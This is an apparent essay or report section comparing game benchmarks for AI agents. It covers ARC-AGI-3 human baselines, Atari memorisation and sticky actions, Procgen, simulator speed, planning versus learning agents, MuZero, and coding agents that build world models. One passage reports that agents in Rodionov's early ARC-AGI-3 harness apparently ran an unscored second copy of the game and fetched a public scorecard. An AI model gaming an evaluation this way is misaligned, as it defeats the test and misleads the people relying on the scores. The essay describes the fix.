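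OpenAI estimated from the recorded games that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since its own model had just scored 38.3% there, but 48% fits well with the completion rate. On that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol with its better settings scored about 10 points below the average tester, whereas a comparison with 100% would suggest it had about a third of human ability.

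momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the analysis to get the result. The accusation goes too far, because the foundation published the rule and the data behind it, and the rule is the same for every model. But the objection to the headline is sound. The 100% for people came from the way the designers selected games and defined the baseline, while the 1% for machines was an average result. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* raises the same objection to the foundation's earlier, non-interactive puzzles, for which the leaderboard also listed people at 100%. By its reading of the technical paper, the figure should have been about 53%.

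The 42% may in turn understate what people can do. Participants received $115–140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and had about 20 minutes per game. Half of the failed attempts ended within six minutes, so many people seem to have given up rather than run out of time. The foundation left out the sessions of people who raced through the games looking for easy ones, but moderately bored participants would still be in the data.

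### Astra and the median tester

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. Buntz (2026), in a news report for *R&D World*, specifies that this figure covers the levels Astra completed in a run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

This result is stronger because the foundation's baseline is the median of only the testers who solved the level, which leaves out those who got stuck. Astra beat that median, but the run's score of 98.6% hardly reflects the margin. An agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline has a squared ratio of 4, which the cap cuts to 1.15. ARC-AGI-3 scores can show that an agent has caught up with people, but the action counts are needed to see how far ahead it is.

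Two of Canaan and colleagues' conditions still differ between the people and the models. The people earned their bonus for solving games, not for using fewer actions, so they would probably have done better if told to use as few as possible. Neither side knew the scoring rule, but a model that can think at length before each action has less reason to try things out.

The other difference is compute. The foundation names data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent player should save, and uses the number of actions as a proxy for all of them. The number of actions tracks data and risk reasonably well but leaves out computation. Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or $315 per game. A human participant cost roughly $13–21 per game including the bonus, based on about nine games tried per session. Canaan and colleagues suggest comparing monetary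 cost when a machine might replace a person, and by that measure the median tester was still at least fifteen times cheaper.

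## Control, repeatability and scale of simulation

Researchers can send a program back to the first frame of a game as often as an experiment requires, whereas a person can meet a puzzle for the first time only once. This repeatability is part of the sixth advantage that Vinyals and colleagues list, which is that games are simulations researchers can control precisely and run in large numbers. Both features have drawbacks, because an agent can memorise a game that repeats exactly, and a game that runs far faster than real time favours agents that need centuries of practice.

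### What control gives

The simplest control is a fixed start. The same Atari game can begin slightly differently depending on the values in the console's timers and memory, so ALE includes code that always produces the same opening. ALE can also save a game and return to it, which planning agents use for their search.

Where a game does involve chance, researchers can fix the random seed, the number from which a program computes all its apparently random choices. *StarCraft II* is mostly deterministic, meaning that the same actions lead to the same result. According to Vinyals and colleagues, its two main random elements are weapon speed and the order in which the game updates its units, and setting a seed removes or reduces both. Seeds also make comparisons fairer when a game draws a new map each time and some maps are much easier than others. Two agents that play the same 100 seeds get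 the same maps, so neither can win by drawing easier ones.

Fixed rules also allow exact replay. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) wrote a fast training copy of an online strategy game in which two players spread armies over a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. To check the copy, they replayed the moves from 10,000 recorded matches between ranked players and compared the board with the one from the website's own engine. The two agreed on the owner and army size of every cell after every turn. A single wrong rule would have produced a wrong cell within a few turns, and the error would then have grown.

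The most useful kind of control for finding out what an agent has learned is changing one thing and leaving everything else alone. This is hard with the original Atari games, which exist only as machine code. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) rewrites more than 45 of them from scratch so that a few lines of code can change a rule. In *Kangaroo*, for example, a researcher can move the ladders, remove the monkeys or penalise the player for punching. The researchers trained agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them, without further training, on altered versions. Scores fell on most of the alterations, including some that made the game easier and some that changed only the graphics.

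The rewritten games are easier to edit but less exact. JAXtari doesn't imitate the console's hardware, so timing, collisions and rare events can differ from the originals. The main evidence that the games match the originals is that agents have similar learning curves and reach scores of the same order of magnitude. This is enough for comparing agents within JAXtari, but not for comparing JAXtari scores with ALE scores. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some alterations change the best strategy, so a lower score after a change doesn't always mean the agent had learned a shortcut.

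### The Brute

The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of random numbers, and in the original Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by learning a list of button presses and ignoring the screen. Researchers call such a policy open-loop, and one that responds to the screen closed-loop. In a deterministic game, the score alone doesn't show which kind of policy an agent has learned.

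To show how far memorising could go, some of the researchers behind the 2017 review by Machado and colleagues wrote an agent called the Brute. It works in three steps:

1. It treats everything that has happened since the start of the episode as one history, and stores all the histories it has seen as a tree. The start of the game is the root, and each action leads to a new branch.
2. After each episode, it goes back along the path it took and updates the value of every action on it.
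3. In the next episode, it follows the most valuable path so far and occasionally tries a random action. It experiments less at points it has already visited often.

In a deterministic game, the update in the second step is

q(h, a) = r + γ · max q(h′, b),

where r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the history that results, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over all next actions b. Actions that the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity. One try is enough to learn what an action does, because its result never changes.

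Suppose the Brute earns 300 points in its first episode. In the second, it repeats the first 400 moves, then happens to go left where it had gone right, and finishes with 450. From then on it goes left at that point, without needing to know that an enemy was standing on the right. Its histories include the screens, but in a deterministic game the actions determine the screens, so the screens add no information.

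The Brute is crude, but in a 2015 comparison it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues added a small amount of randomness to ALE to separate the two kinds of policy. On each frame, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent chooses action a at frame t, the game executes

A(t) = a with probability 1 − ς, and A(t−1) with probability ς.

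They recommend setting the stickiness ς to 0.25. A new action then takes effect immediately 75% of the time. The chance that it arrives exactly k frames late is ς^k · (1 − ς), or about 19% for one frame and 5% for two. (The paper prints this formula with the two factors swapped, which would make the average delay three frames instead of a third of a frame.)

An average delay of a third of a frame, less than six thousandths of a second, is too short for a person to notice, but it ruins a memorised sequence of actions. If the sequence changes action 20 times and each change has a 75% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 20 do is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. After the first late change, the game no longer matches the one the agent memorised.

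This was tested by training the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames each, with and without sticky actions. Scores were averaged over the last 100 training episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
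| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in the deterministic game but far less than DQN with sticky actions. With sticky actions, its scores on *Asterix* and *Seaquest* were close to the 288 and 108 that the random player got in the original ALE paper. DQN's score on *Asterix* fell from 3,501 to 3,123 with sticky actions, but this drop is smaller than the standard deviation between its runs (420), so it may be noise.

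Sticky actions were also meant to leave the games' difficulty unchanged for agents that do watch the screen, and this mostly worked. Over 60 games, DQN and a second learning agent did worse than in earlier published results on only three, *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Pong*.

If the random repeats come from a seeded generator, anyone with the seed and the agent's actions can reproduce the game, but the agent can't predict the repeats while playing.

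### Other ways to add randomness

Before 2017, research groups had tried several other ways to discourage memorising. Machado and colleagues compare them:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random waiting at the start | The agent does nothing for a random number of frames, then plays normally | The rest of the game is deterministic, and waiting has no effect in *Freeway* |
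| Starts from human play | Each episode begins at a point taken from a person's game | The rest is deterministic, and a late start can make the full score unreachable, as in *Pong* |
| Random actions | The game replaces a small share of the agent's actions with random ones | One wrong move can be fatal, for example at the edge of the pyramid in *Q\*bert* |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | The agent can't react until the action ends, and its new action always takes effect at once |
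| Real-time play | The game doesn't wait, so communication delays vary | Results depend on the computer and are hard to reproduce |

Changing only the start of a game does little to stop an agent like the Brute from memorising it. If the game begins with a wait of 0 to 30 frames, there are only 31 versions to memorise. Such methods also allow tricks that need perfect timing, such as exploiting a bug in *Q\*bert*.

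Random frame skips are the most similar alternative to sticky actions. A simple random delay is worse than either in a game like *Q\*bert*, because an agent that detects it is about to jump off the pyramid has to wait until the delay has passed. With sticky actions, it can let go of the joystick, and the game will probably register this in time.

### Computer-generated levels

An agent that responds to the screen may still play well only on the levels it trained on. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) argued that sticky actions are only a superficial remedy for memorisation, because the agent still meets nearly identical situations repeatedly. They introduced Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. Each seed gives a different level, with its own layout, graphics, and times and places for enemies to appear.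 Researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others, as they would with any other machine learning method.

In their first experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Each agent trained for 200 million steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and then played levels it had never seen. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on the training levels, once the set was large enough. The researchers think that a large set acts as a curriculum, in which the agent applies what it learned on one level to the next.

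The second experiment imitated Atari more directly. Agents always played the same levels in the same order and had to start again whenever they failed. In most games they became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. The team then put the levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing that carried over, although their training scores had risen steadily.

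These experiments show that a rising score on a fixed game isn't enough to tell whether an agent has learned a general skill or memorised the level. They don't show that Atari agents have learned nothing general. *Pong*, for example, has no sequence of levels to memorise. The figure of 10,000 also comes from one algorithm with one size of network, and larger networks in the same paper did better on new levels.

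Testing many sizes of training set takes too much computing time for routine use, since a single run takes about 24 hours on a graphics card. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend training on 500 levels and testing on new ones. Researchers wrote all 16 Procgen games, so the benchmark lacks another advantage claimed for games, that people other than researchers made them. For a 2020 competition described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers wrote four more games and kept them for scoring, so entries were tested on new rules as well as new levels.

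### How fast the simulators run

The original ALE ran at up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times faster than the console. Researchers usually allow 200 million frames for training on one game, or about 38 days of play at the console's speed. ALE could simulate them in a little over nine hours, not counting the time the agent needs to learn.

Current simulators are much faster, mostly because they run many copies of a game at once:

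| Simulator | Speed per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| ALE, as first released | 6,000 frames | Not stated |
| EnvPool | up to 280,000 steps | Two 64-core server processors |
| ALE-VectorEnv | up to 360,000 steps | Two 64-core server processors |
| JAXtari | at least 1 million steps | One A100 graphics card |
| Generals.io copy | 42.8 million turns | One H200 graphics card |

The middle three rows come from Delfosse and colleagues, and the last from Straka and colleagues. Speeds from different papers aren't always comparable. *Octax* (2025), which presents even older arcade games rewritten for graphics cards, reports that EnvPool runs at up to a million Atari frames a second. The difference may be partly one of units, because 280,000 steps of four frames each make about 1.1 million frames.

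Simulators on graphics cards are fast because they run many copies of a game at once, though each copy can be slow. The Generals.io figure comes from 262,144 games running side by side, each at about 163 turns a second. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes a simulation of the console that runs *Pong* on an old consumer graphics card at about 2,500 steps a second with one copy and about 3 million with 4,096 copies. Fast simulators therefore help most when an agent can learn from thousands of games at the same time, and they don't make one long game finish any sooner.

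Training the agent now often takes longer than running the game. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents from screen images for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At a million steps a second, running the games alone would take less than two minutes. When the agents received lists of objects instead of images, the whole run took under 17 minutes.

### Agents that need centuries of practice

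Straka and colleagues used their simulator to train an agent by having it play against itself, with no human games and a reward based only on winning or losing. Training took seven days on four graphics cards. The agent then played on the public website for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The large training runs lasted about 39,000 rounds, and each card simulated 262,144 turns per round. Four cards therefore simulated about 41 billion turns. At the website's speed of half a second per turn, that is roughly 650 years of play, compared with 20 years for a person who played eight hours a day for 60 years.

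The result measures how well the agent plays but gives little information about how quickly it learns. If a comparison counts only the final score, and practice is easy to get, an agent that gains a few points from ten times as much practice will move up the ranking. This favours methods that improve slowly over a very long time, and research groups that can afford to run them. Those methods may be useless where experience is slow or dangerous to collect. A robot arm can't practise for 650 years, and it would be unacceptable for a medical system to learn by trial and error on millions of patients.

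Researchers usually respond by fixing the amount of experience an agent gets. A limit of 200 million frames per game is still used, for example in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), but by human standards it hardly limits practice. The Atari 100k benchmark allows one five-hundredth as much. According to *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a learning agent of that name, agents get about two hours of play per game, which is 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames because each action is repeated for four frames. The benchmark's 26 games exclude those that require advanced exploration or memory, so it measures quick learning on the more approachable Atari games.

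### What a cap on experience leaves free

Limiting an agent's experience doesn't limit its computation, because the agent can store what it has seen and learn from it repeatedly. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compares BBF, the agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster*, with two larger versions, all given the same two hours of play.

| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | Graphics card time |
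|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| Five BBF networks that average their estimates | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |
| One BBF network, five times as wide | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |

The group of five networks scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for plain BBF. It used no extra frames but took eight times the computing. The gain is modest, since the group beat plain BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. The third row shows that size alone didn't help. To save time, Feigenbaum and colleagues had every agent learn from each step only a quarter as often as BBF does at its best. This is probably one reason BBF scored 0.84 here, when in 2023 it scored slightly above 1.

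Agents that build their own model of the game can also get round the limit by practising inside that model, because this imagined experience doesn't count towards the 100,000 steps. *NASDAQ* reports a mean human-normalised score of 1.25 for DreamerV3, an agent of this kind, compared with 0.93 for the paper's own agent. The imagined practice again requires extra computation.

Whether a training method looks like an improvement can depend on whether agents are compared after equal time or equal experience. Straka and colleagues trained agents on only part of their experience, keeping the moves whose results differed most from what the agent expected. After 24 hours, these agents were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of agents trained on all their experience. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. After the same number of simulated turns, the two groups were about level. The method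 reduces the computation in each round of learning, and an experiment that counted only turns would not have shown this benefit. A fair report therefore needs to give the score, the amount of experience and the computing time.

### Games that wait

Most game testbeds pause between moves until the agent acts, which allows tests of very slow agents. The planners in the ALE paper took about 15 seconds per decision and made up to 3,600 decisions in a five-minute game, so one game could take 15 hours. A real console would have run through 900 frames while the planner chose its first move.

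Language models are slow in the same way, so AI GameStore pauses its games after every second of play. According to Ying and colleagues, many models needed at least 20 minutes for a two-minute session.

Pausing helps the model by removing the time pressure that makes many action games hard for people. But it also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the model must commit to a full second of key presses without seeing their effects, whereas a person can react to an obstacle within that second. How much each change matters depends on the game. A future model that beats people under these rules will not have shown that it can play at human speed.

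A paused game also can't test how an agent manages its time. When the game keeps running, a good agent acts quickly if a delay is dangerous and thinks longer if it isn't.

### Atari with a real joystick

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) restored that pressure with a robot, built at Keen Technologies, that moves an ordinary Atari joystick with three small motors. A camera watches a five-inch screen showing the game at its normal 60 frames a second, and square barcodes beside the picture encode the agent's rewards. The equipment costs under $1,000.

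The game no longer pauses for the agent. About 165 milliseconds pass between something appearing on the screen and the joystick moving, not counting the time the agent takes to choose an action. This delay is similar to a person's reaction time, and the game advances ten frames during it. The agent sends its action first, then learns while the next image is on its way.

The agent learned all six games the team tried: *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Assault*, *Asterix* and *Kangaroo*. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and the team repeated every game at least four times, for a total of about 145 hours without human help. The team first had to fix several faults in the design. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out, and the robot's jerky movements damaged the joystick until the team smoothed them.

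Physical experiments can't be sped up, so five runs of 200 million frames on each of the 57 standard Atari games would keep one robot busy for about 30 years. Javed and colleagues ran their robot for five and a half hours at a time, which is only 1.2 million frames per run, so they were in effect working under a strict limit on experience.

The team also lost exact repeatability. After training the agent for six hours on one robot, they moved it to a second robot with the same design and parts, and it did worse on all six games. In *Pong*, it moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball, presumably because the second joystick responded at slightly different moments. Two copies of an emulator don't differ in this way, so a simulated test would not have revealed the weakness. When the team let the agent keep learning on the second robot in two of the games, its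 play improved again.

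## Putting learning and planning agents on equal terms

Planning agents depend on being able to take moves back, which a program can do inside an emulator but a robot moving a real joystick can't. ALE's save command copies the console's memory, registers and address counters, and its restore command puts them back. A planner can save the game, push the joystick left for a few frames, count the points, restore the game and try right instead. Because the original emulator was deterministic, repeating a trial's moves in the real game gave exactly the same result.

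A learning agent can play the same game without using either command, so researchers can test both kinds of agent on one Atari game and compare their points. But the planner tries out moves before making them and the learner doesn't, so the scores alone can't show which method is better.

### Two ways to search an Atari game

Even with a perfect simulator, a planner can't try all 18^60 sequences of actions that fit into one second of play. The agents in the ALE paper chose an action only every fifth frame, which still leaves 18^12 sequences, or about 10^15. At ALE's original top speed of 6,000 frames a second, trying them all would take roughly 30,000 years for a single decision.

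Bellemare and colleagues tested two methods that try only some of these futures. Breadth-first search works level by level:

1. From the current state, simulate each of the 18 actions for five frames and save the 18 states that result.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue until the budget of 133,000 simulated frames runs out.
3. Work backwards from the last states to the first. The value of a state is the largest r + γ·V(s′) over its actions, where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount.
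4. Play the action that begins the best branch, then start again at the next decision.

The first three levels contain 18 + 324 + 5,832 = 6,174 states and use 30,870 frames. The fourth level would need another 524,880 frames, about four times the budget, so the search stops partway through that level, a third of a second ahead. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to pick up a swimmer and surface before its air runs out, such a search can dodge a fish but doesn't look far enough ahead to detect the benefit of surfacing.

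UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees, runs 500 simulations per decision and looks up to 300 frames ahead, which is five seconds. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Walk down the tree of states explored so far. At each state, choose the action with the highest total of two numbers: its average return so far and a bonus that is larger for actions with fewer trials.
2. On reaching a state with an untried action, try that action and add the new state to the tree.
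3. From there, press random buttons up to the five-second limit.
4. Add up the discounted rewards and update the average of every state on the path.

If two actions have nearly the same average, the bonus sends the next simulation to the one with fewer trials, so one unlucky result doesn't rule out a good action. After the last simulation, the agent plays the action it tried most often from the current state.

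Bellemare and colleagues also made the search more efficient. The agent kept the part of the tree below the action it played. It also merged actions that led to identical emulator states. In *Beam Rider*, for example, pressing down has the same effect as pressing nothing.

UCT simulates at most 500 × 300 = 150,000 frames per decision, close to the limit for breadth-first search. The large difference between their scores therefore comes mainly from how each method distributes its simulated frames across the search tree.

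### What the Atari planners scored

The two search methods together beat every learner and every simple baseline on 49 of the 55 games, and UCT alone had the top score on 45.

| Game | Breadth-first search | UCT | Best learner | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 2,136 | 290,700 | 987 | 650 |
| *Seaquest* | 288 | 5,132 | 665 | 451 |
| *Space Invaders* | 112 | 2,718 | 250 | 271 |
| *Pong* | −20.7 | 21 | −19 | −20.8 |
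| *Freeway* | 0 | 0.4 | 19.1 | 22.5 |
| *Private Eye* | 58 | 100 | 684 | 1,947 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |

Access to the simulator did not guarantee a planner a high score. On *Space Invaders*, breadth-first search scored less than the random player, which averaged 156. On *Asterix*, however, UCT scored almost 300 times as much as the best learner of 2012, and far more than DQN, which reached about 6,000 in 2015.

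UCT took about 15 hours of computing time to play each five-minute game, and Bellemare and colleagues ran ten games of each title. UCT needed no training, but at 150,000 frames per decision it could simulate up to 540 million frames in one game. A learner trained for at most 90 million frames in total, and could then play any number of games with almost no computation per game. Whether the learner or the planner needs less computation overall depends on how many games it has to play.

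Four of the six games that the search methods lost have rare rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull to reach a key, which gives the first points. This takes much longer than five seconds, so every simulation returns zero. With all the averages equal, the bonus spreads the trials evenly and UCT chooses almost at random. The learners hardly did better, since they had to find the key by chance before they could learn anything from it.

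In *Freeway*, one baseline scored 21 by holding down a single action, which must have been "up". The planner UCT scored 0.4, because its random button presses rarely carry the chicken across the road within the five seconds it searches ahead. The learners did well here, so neither kind of agent is always better at reaching distant rewards. Which one does better depends on whether the learner's random practice finds the reward and how far ahead the planner searches.

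### The 2018 comparison of apples and oranges

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, tests agents on games the agents' developers haven't seen. The games are written in a simple description language, which makes it easy to add new ones. In the planning tracks, an agent gets a forward model, a simulator that can copy the game's state and advance it. A planner has 40 milliseconds per move, according to *General Video Game AI*, a survey of the competition by Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018). If it takes between 40 and 50, the game plays "do nothing" instead, and beyond 50 the organisers disqualify the agent. UCT's 15 seconds on Atari were 375 times as long as the 40-millisecond limit.

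Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, connected these games to standard learning software and compared three learning agents with three kinds of planner on eight games. They called this "comparing apples and oranges". The learners practised for a million frames on the first level of each game, working from screenshots and without a simulator. The planners had a simulator but no practice, and their scores came from an earlier study. The table gives the best score from each group.

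| Game | Random play | Best planner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aliens* | 52 | 80.4 | 77 |
| *Wait For Breakfast* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Frogs* | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Missile Command* | −2.2 | 6.8 | 8 |
| *Seaquest* | 17.2 | 638 | 1,200 |
| *Boulder Dash* | 1.4 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| *Zelda* | −5.2 | 7.6 | 6 |
| *Superman* | 4 | 6,699 | 800 |

The planners won five games, the learners won two, and they tied on one. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues concluded that planners had a slight advantage, with large variations between games. The evidence for that advantage is thin, because each learner had only one training run per game and picking the best of three agents on each side hides how uneven the agents were. Monte Carlo tree search, the family that UCT belongs to, won *Superman* by a wide margin but did worse than random play on *Missile Command*.

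The amounts of practice and planning time were also arbitrary. The learners had a million frames, one two-hundredth of the usual Atari allowance, so more practice might have reversed some of their defeats. A planner with 15 seconds per move instead of 40 milliseconds might have won *Seaquest*.

*Frogs* is a road-crossing game much like *Freeway*, but this time two of the three planners won every game and the learners never reached the other side. The game gives a reward only for arriving, and random practice never found it within a million frames. Iterative Width, one of the two winning planners, looks for states in which something about the world has changed, so it keeps moving into new situations even when it finds no points.

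The 2018 learning competition shows how much a simulator helps on an unfamiliar level. Entrants could train for as long as they liked on two levels of each game, and the organisers then tested the agents on three others. They also ran OLETS, a planning agent with access to the forward model. On the first game, DQN scored 61.5 on level 3, against 41.7 for OLETS, but level 3 was very similar to one of the practice levels. On level 4, DQN scored −1 and OLETS 48.6. DQN's practice hardly carried over to level 4, while OLETS had a simulator for every level it played.

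A planner can get a game's rules in written form as well as through a simulator. *Planning from Video Game Descriptions* (Vellido, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2021) automatically translates these games' written rules into PDDL, the language that classical planning programs read. A planner with the written rules knows the conditions for winning before it makes a move, while one with only a simulator has to come across a win in a trial. The translated rules leave out chance, so a separate module monitors the game and triggers replanning whenever events depart from the plan.

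### MuZero learns the model it searches

Until 2019, the strongest tree-search programs needed somebody to supply the rules. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, used them to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses inside the search with a neural network that the agent trains by playing. Their agent, MuZero, has three parts:

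- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns the recent observations into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. On Atari the input is the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the reward and the next hidden state for an imagined action a.
- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) gives a probability for each action and an estimate v of the reward still to come.

MuZero searches a tree much as UCT does, but it uses g instead of the emulator and v instead of random button presses. The probabilities p steer the search towards promising actions, so MuZero can use just 50 simulations per decision on Atari. Each simulation calls g and f at most once.

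To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and predicts five steps ahead from its start, using the actions that the agent really took. It then adjusts all three parts together to bring their predictions closer to three targets. The target for r is the reward that the game gave. The target for p is the share of simulations that the search gave to each action. The target for v is

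z(t) = u(t+1) + γ·u(t+2) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·u(t+n) + γⁿ·ν(t+n),

where the u's are the next n rewards and ν is the search's own estimate of everything after them. Nothing in the training makes the hidden state resemble the screen, so the network can leave out a moving background that has no effect on the score.

| Agent | Median human-normalised score, 57 games | Mean | Frames per game |
|---|---|---|---|
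| R2D2, a learner that doesn't plan | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| LASER, a learner that doesn't plan | 431% | – | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |

MuZero Reanalyze searches its old games again with the newest network to get fresh training targets from the same experience. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules during its search. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero influenced later work on games with chance, complicated sets of actions and learning from less experience.

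MuZero is a learning agent, but how much planning helps it during a test depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues varied how much the trained agent could search. At Go it kept improving up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. On Atari it improved only slightly, and not beyond about 100 simulations, and it played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to no search. Search mattered far more during training. When they replaced search with Q-learning, a standard method without planning, on *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

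*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) later reported similar results from modified versions of MuZero in most of the environments tested. Search helped mainly by producing better training targets and more informative experience, and shallow search was often as good as deep search. The paper also suggested that many popular environments may not fully test sophisticated reasoning. If so, a planning agent's high score on such a game is weak evidence that the agent can plan.

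### Agents that write the rules as a program

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 is not told the rules and cannot save its position, and every move counts towards its score. Several teams in 2026 therefore had a language model write its own simulator. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps a model of the game in Python. The agent is given one program that replays all recorded moves in the model and reports any frame the model fails to reproduce. A second program carries out a plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the real frame differs from the predicted one. With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it finished eight and scored 41.29%.

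Rodionov's earlier test software had loopholes. In one run, an agent appears to have started a second copy of the game and used it as an unscored simulator. UCT does much the same on Atari, and ALE's designers added the save command for that purpose. In ARC-AGI-3, using a simulator this way defeats the purpose of the test, which is to measure how few moves an agent needs to work out the rules. In another run, an agent appears to have downloaded a public scorecard or something similar. Rodionov discarded the results from the old software, hid the games' names, cut off general internet access and made the server reject a second copy of the game.

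*Schema* (September 2026) gives the design in more detail. The agent's program P has the form

(predicted observation, new internal state) = P(internal state, observation, action).

The agent works in a loop of four operations, in whatever order it chooses:

1. **Hypothesise.** It writes or edits P, which lists the objects on the screen and the effects of actions on them.
2. **Certify.** It replays the whole recorded history through P and looks at every wrong prediction.
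3. **Plan.** It picks a goal, which may be an experiment, and searches inside P for moves that reach it. This costs no moves in the game.
4. **Act.** The harness makes the moves one at a time and drops the rest of the plan at the first wrong prediction.

On the third level of *ls20*, for example, P predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. In the replay, P accounted for 138 of the 139 recorded moves. After the agent added a rule for the tile that changes the key's colour, P accounted for all 139, and breadth-first search found a 15-move solution. Four arrow keys allow about a billion sequences of 15 moves, but the search met only 795 different situations before reaching the goal. Breadth-first search performed very poorly on most Atari games, but it works here because so many sequences lead to the same situation.

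### Five things to state

MuZero and Schema both learn a game and plan in it, so calling an agent a "learner" or a "planner" no longer shows what it was given. A comparison must instead include five details about each agent. The table lists these details for four agents.

| | UCT on Atari | 2012 learners on Atari | MuZero on Atari | Schema on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the rules | Emulator with save and restore | None | None, learns a model | None, writes a model |
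| Training before it meets the game | None | None | None | A language model's training on a vast amount of text |
| Practice in the tested game | None | Up to 90 million frames | 20 billion frames, or 200 million for Reanalyze | None, every move counts |
| Computing per move | About 15 seconds | Very little | 50 simulations in its own model | No limit in the scoring |
| Built-in knowledge | Length of the search, merging of identical actions | Hand-designed screen features | Network design and settings from earlier agents | Instructions and tools for writing, checking and searching programs |

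Computing time per move can decide a ranking on its own. *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019) compares two versions of the planning algorithm Iterative Width, the original and a variant that explores by playing out one path at a time. On *Asterix*, with half a second per move, the variant scored 45,780 and the original 1,350. With 32 seconds, the variant scored 66,100 and the original 262,500. More time doesn't always help. On *Boxing*, the original's score fell from 99 with half a second to 79 with 32 seconds.

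Researchers should decide which of the five things to make equal based on the question they are asking. To find out which agent would do better where a good simulator exists, they can let every agent use it. The learner, for example, could practise from saved positions. To find out which agent copes with an unknown game, they have to withhold the simulator from all of them. Some things can't sensibly be made equal, such as MuZero's practice and UCT's thinking time. In those cases, it is best to report scores at several levels of each, so that readers can see where the agents' ranking changes.

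### Does the agent need the program?

Schema's results look like strong evidence for writing the rules as code. With Claude Fable 5, it scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool that can also run programs and keep notes. Its developers then tested Schema with one part removed at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human solutions.

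| Version | Score on the ten games |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No checking of predictions during play | 52.4% |
| Description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No search tools | 59.2% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |

Every part of the agent seems to matter. On the fifth level of *ls20*, the version without search started with a program that passed all 252 checks, but it worked out its routes by hand and took 233 moves, compared with 65 for the full version. Learning the rules and planning well with them are separate skills, even within a single agent. Without checks during play, the agent often continued with a plan after its program had made a wrong prediction. Such moves made up 58% of its moves on the ten games.

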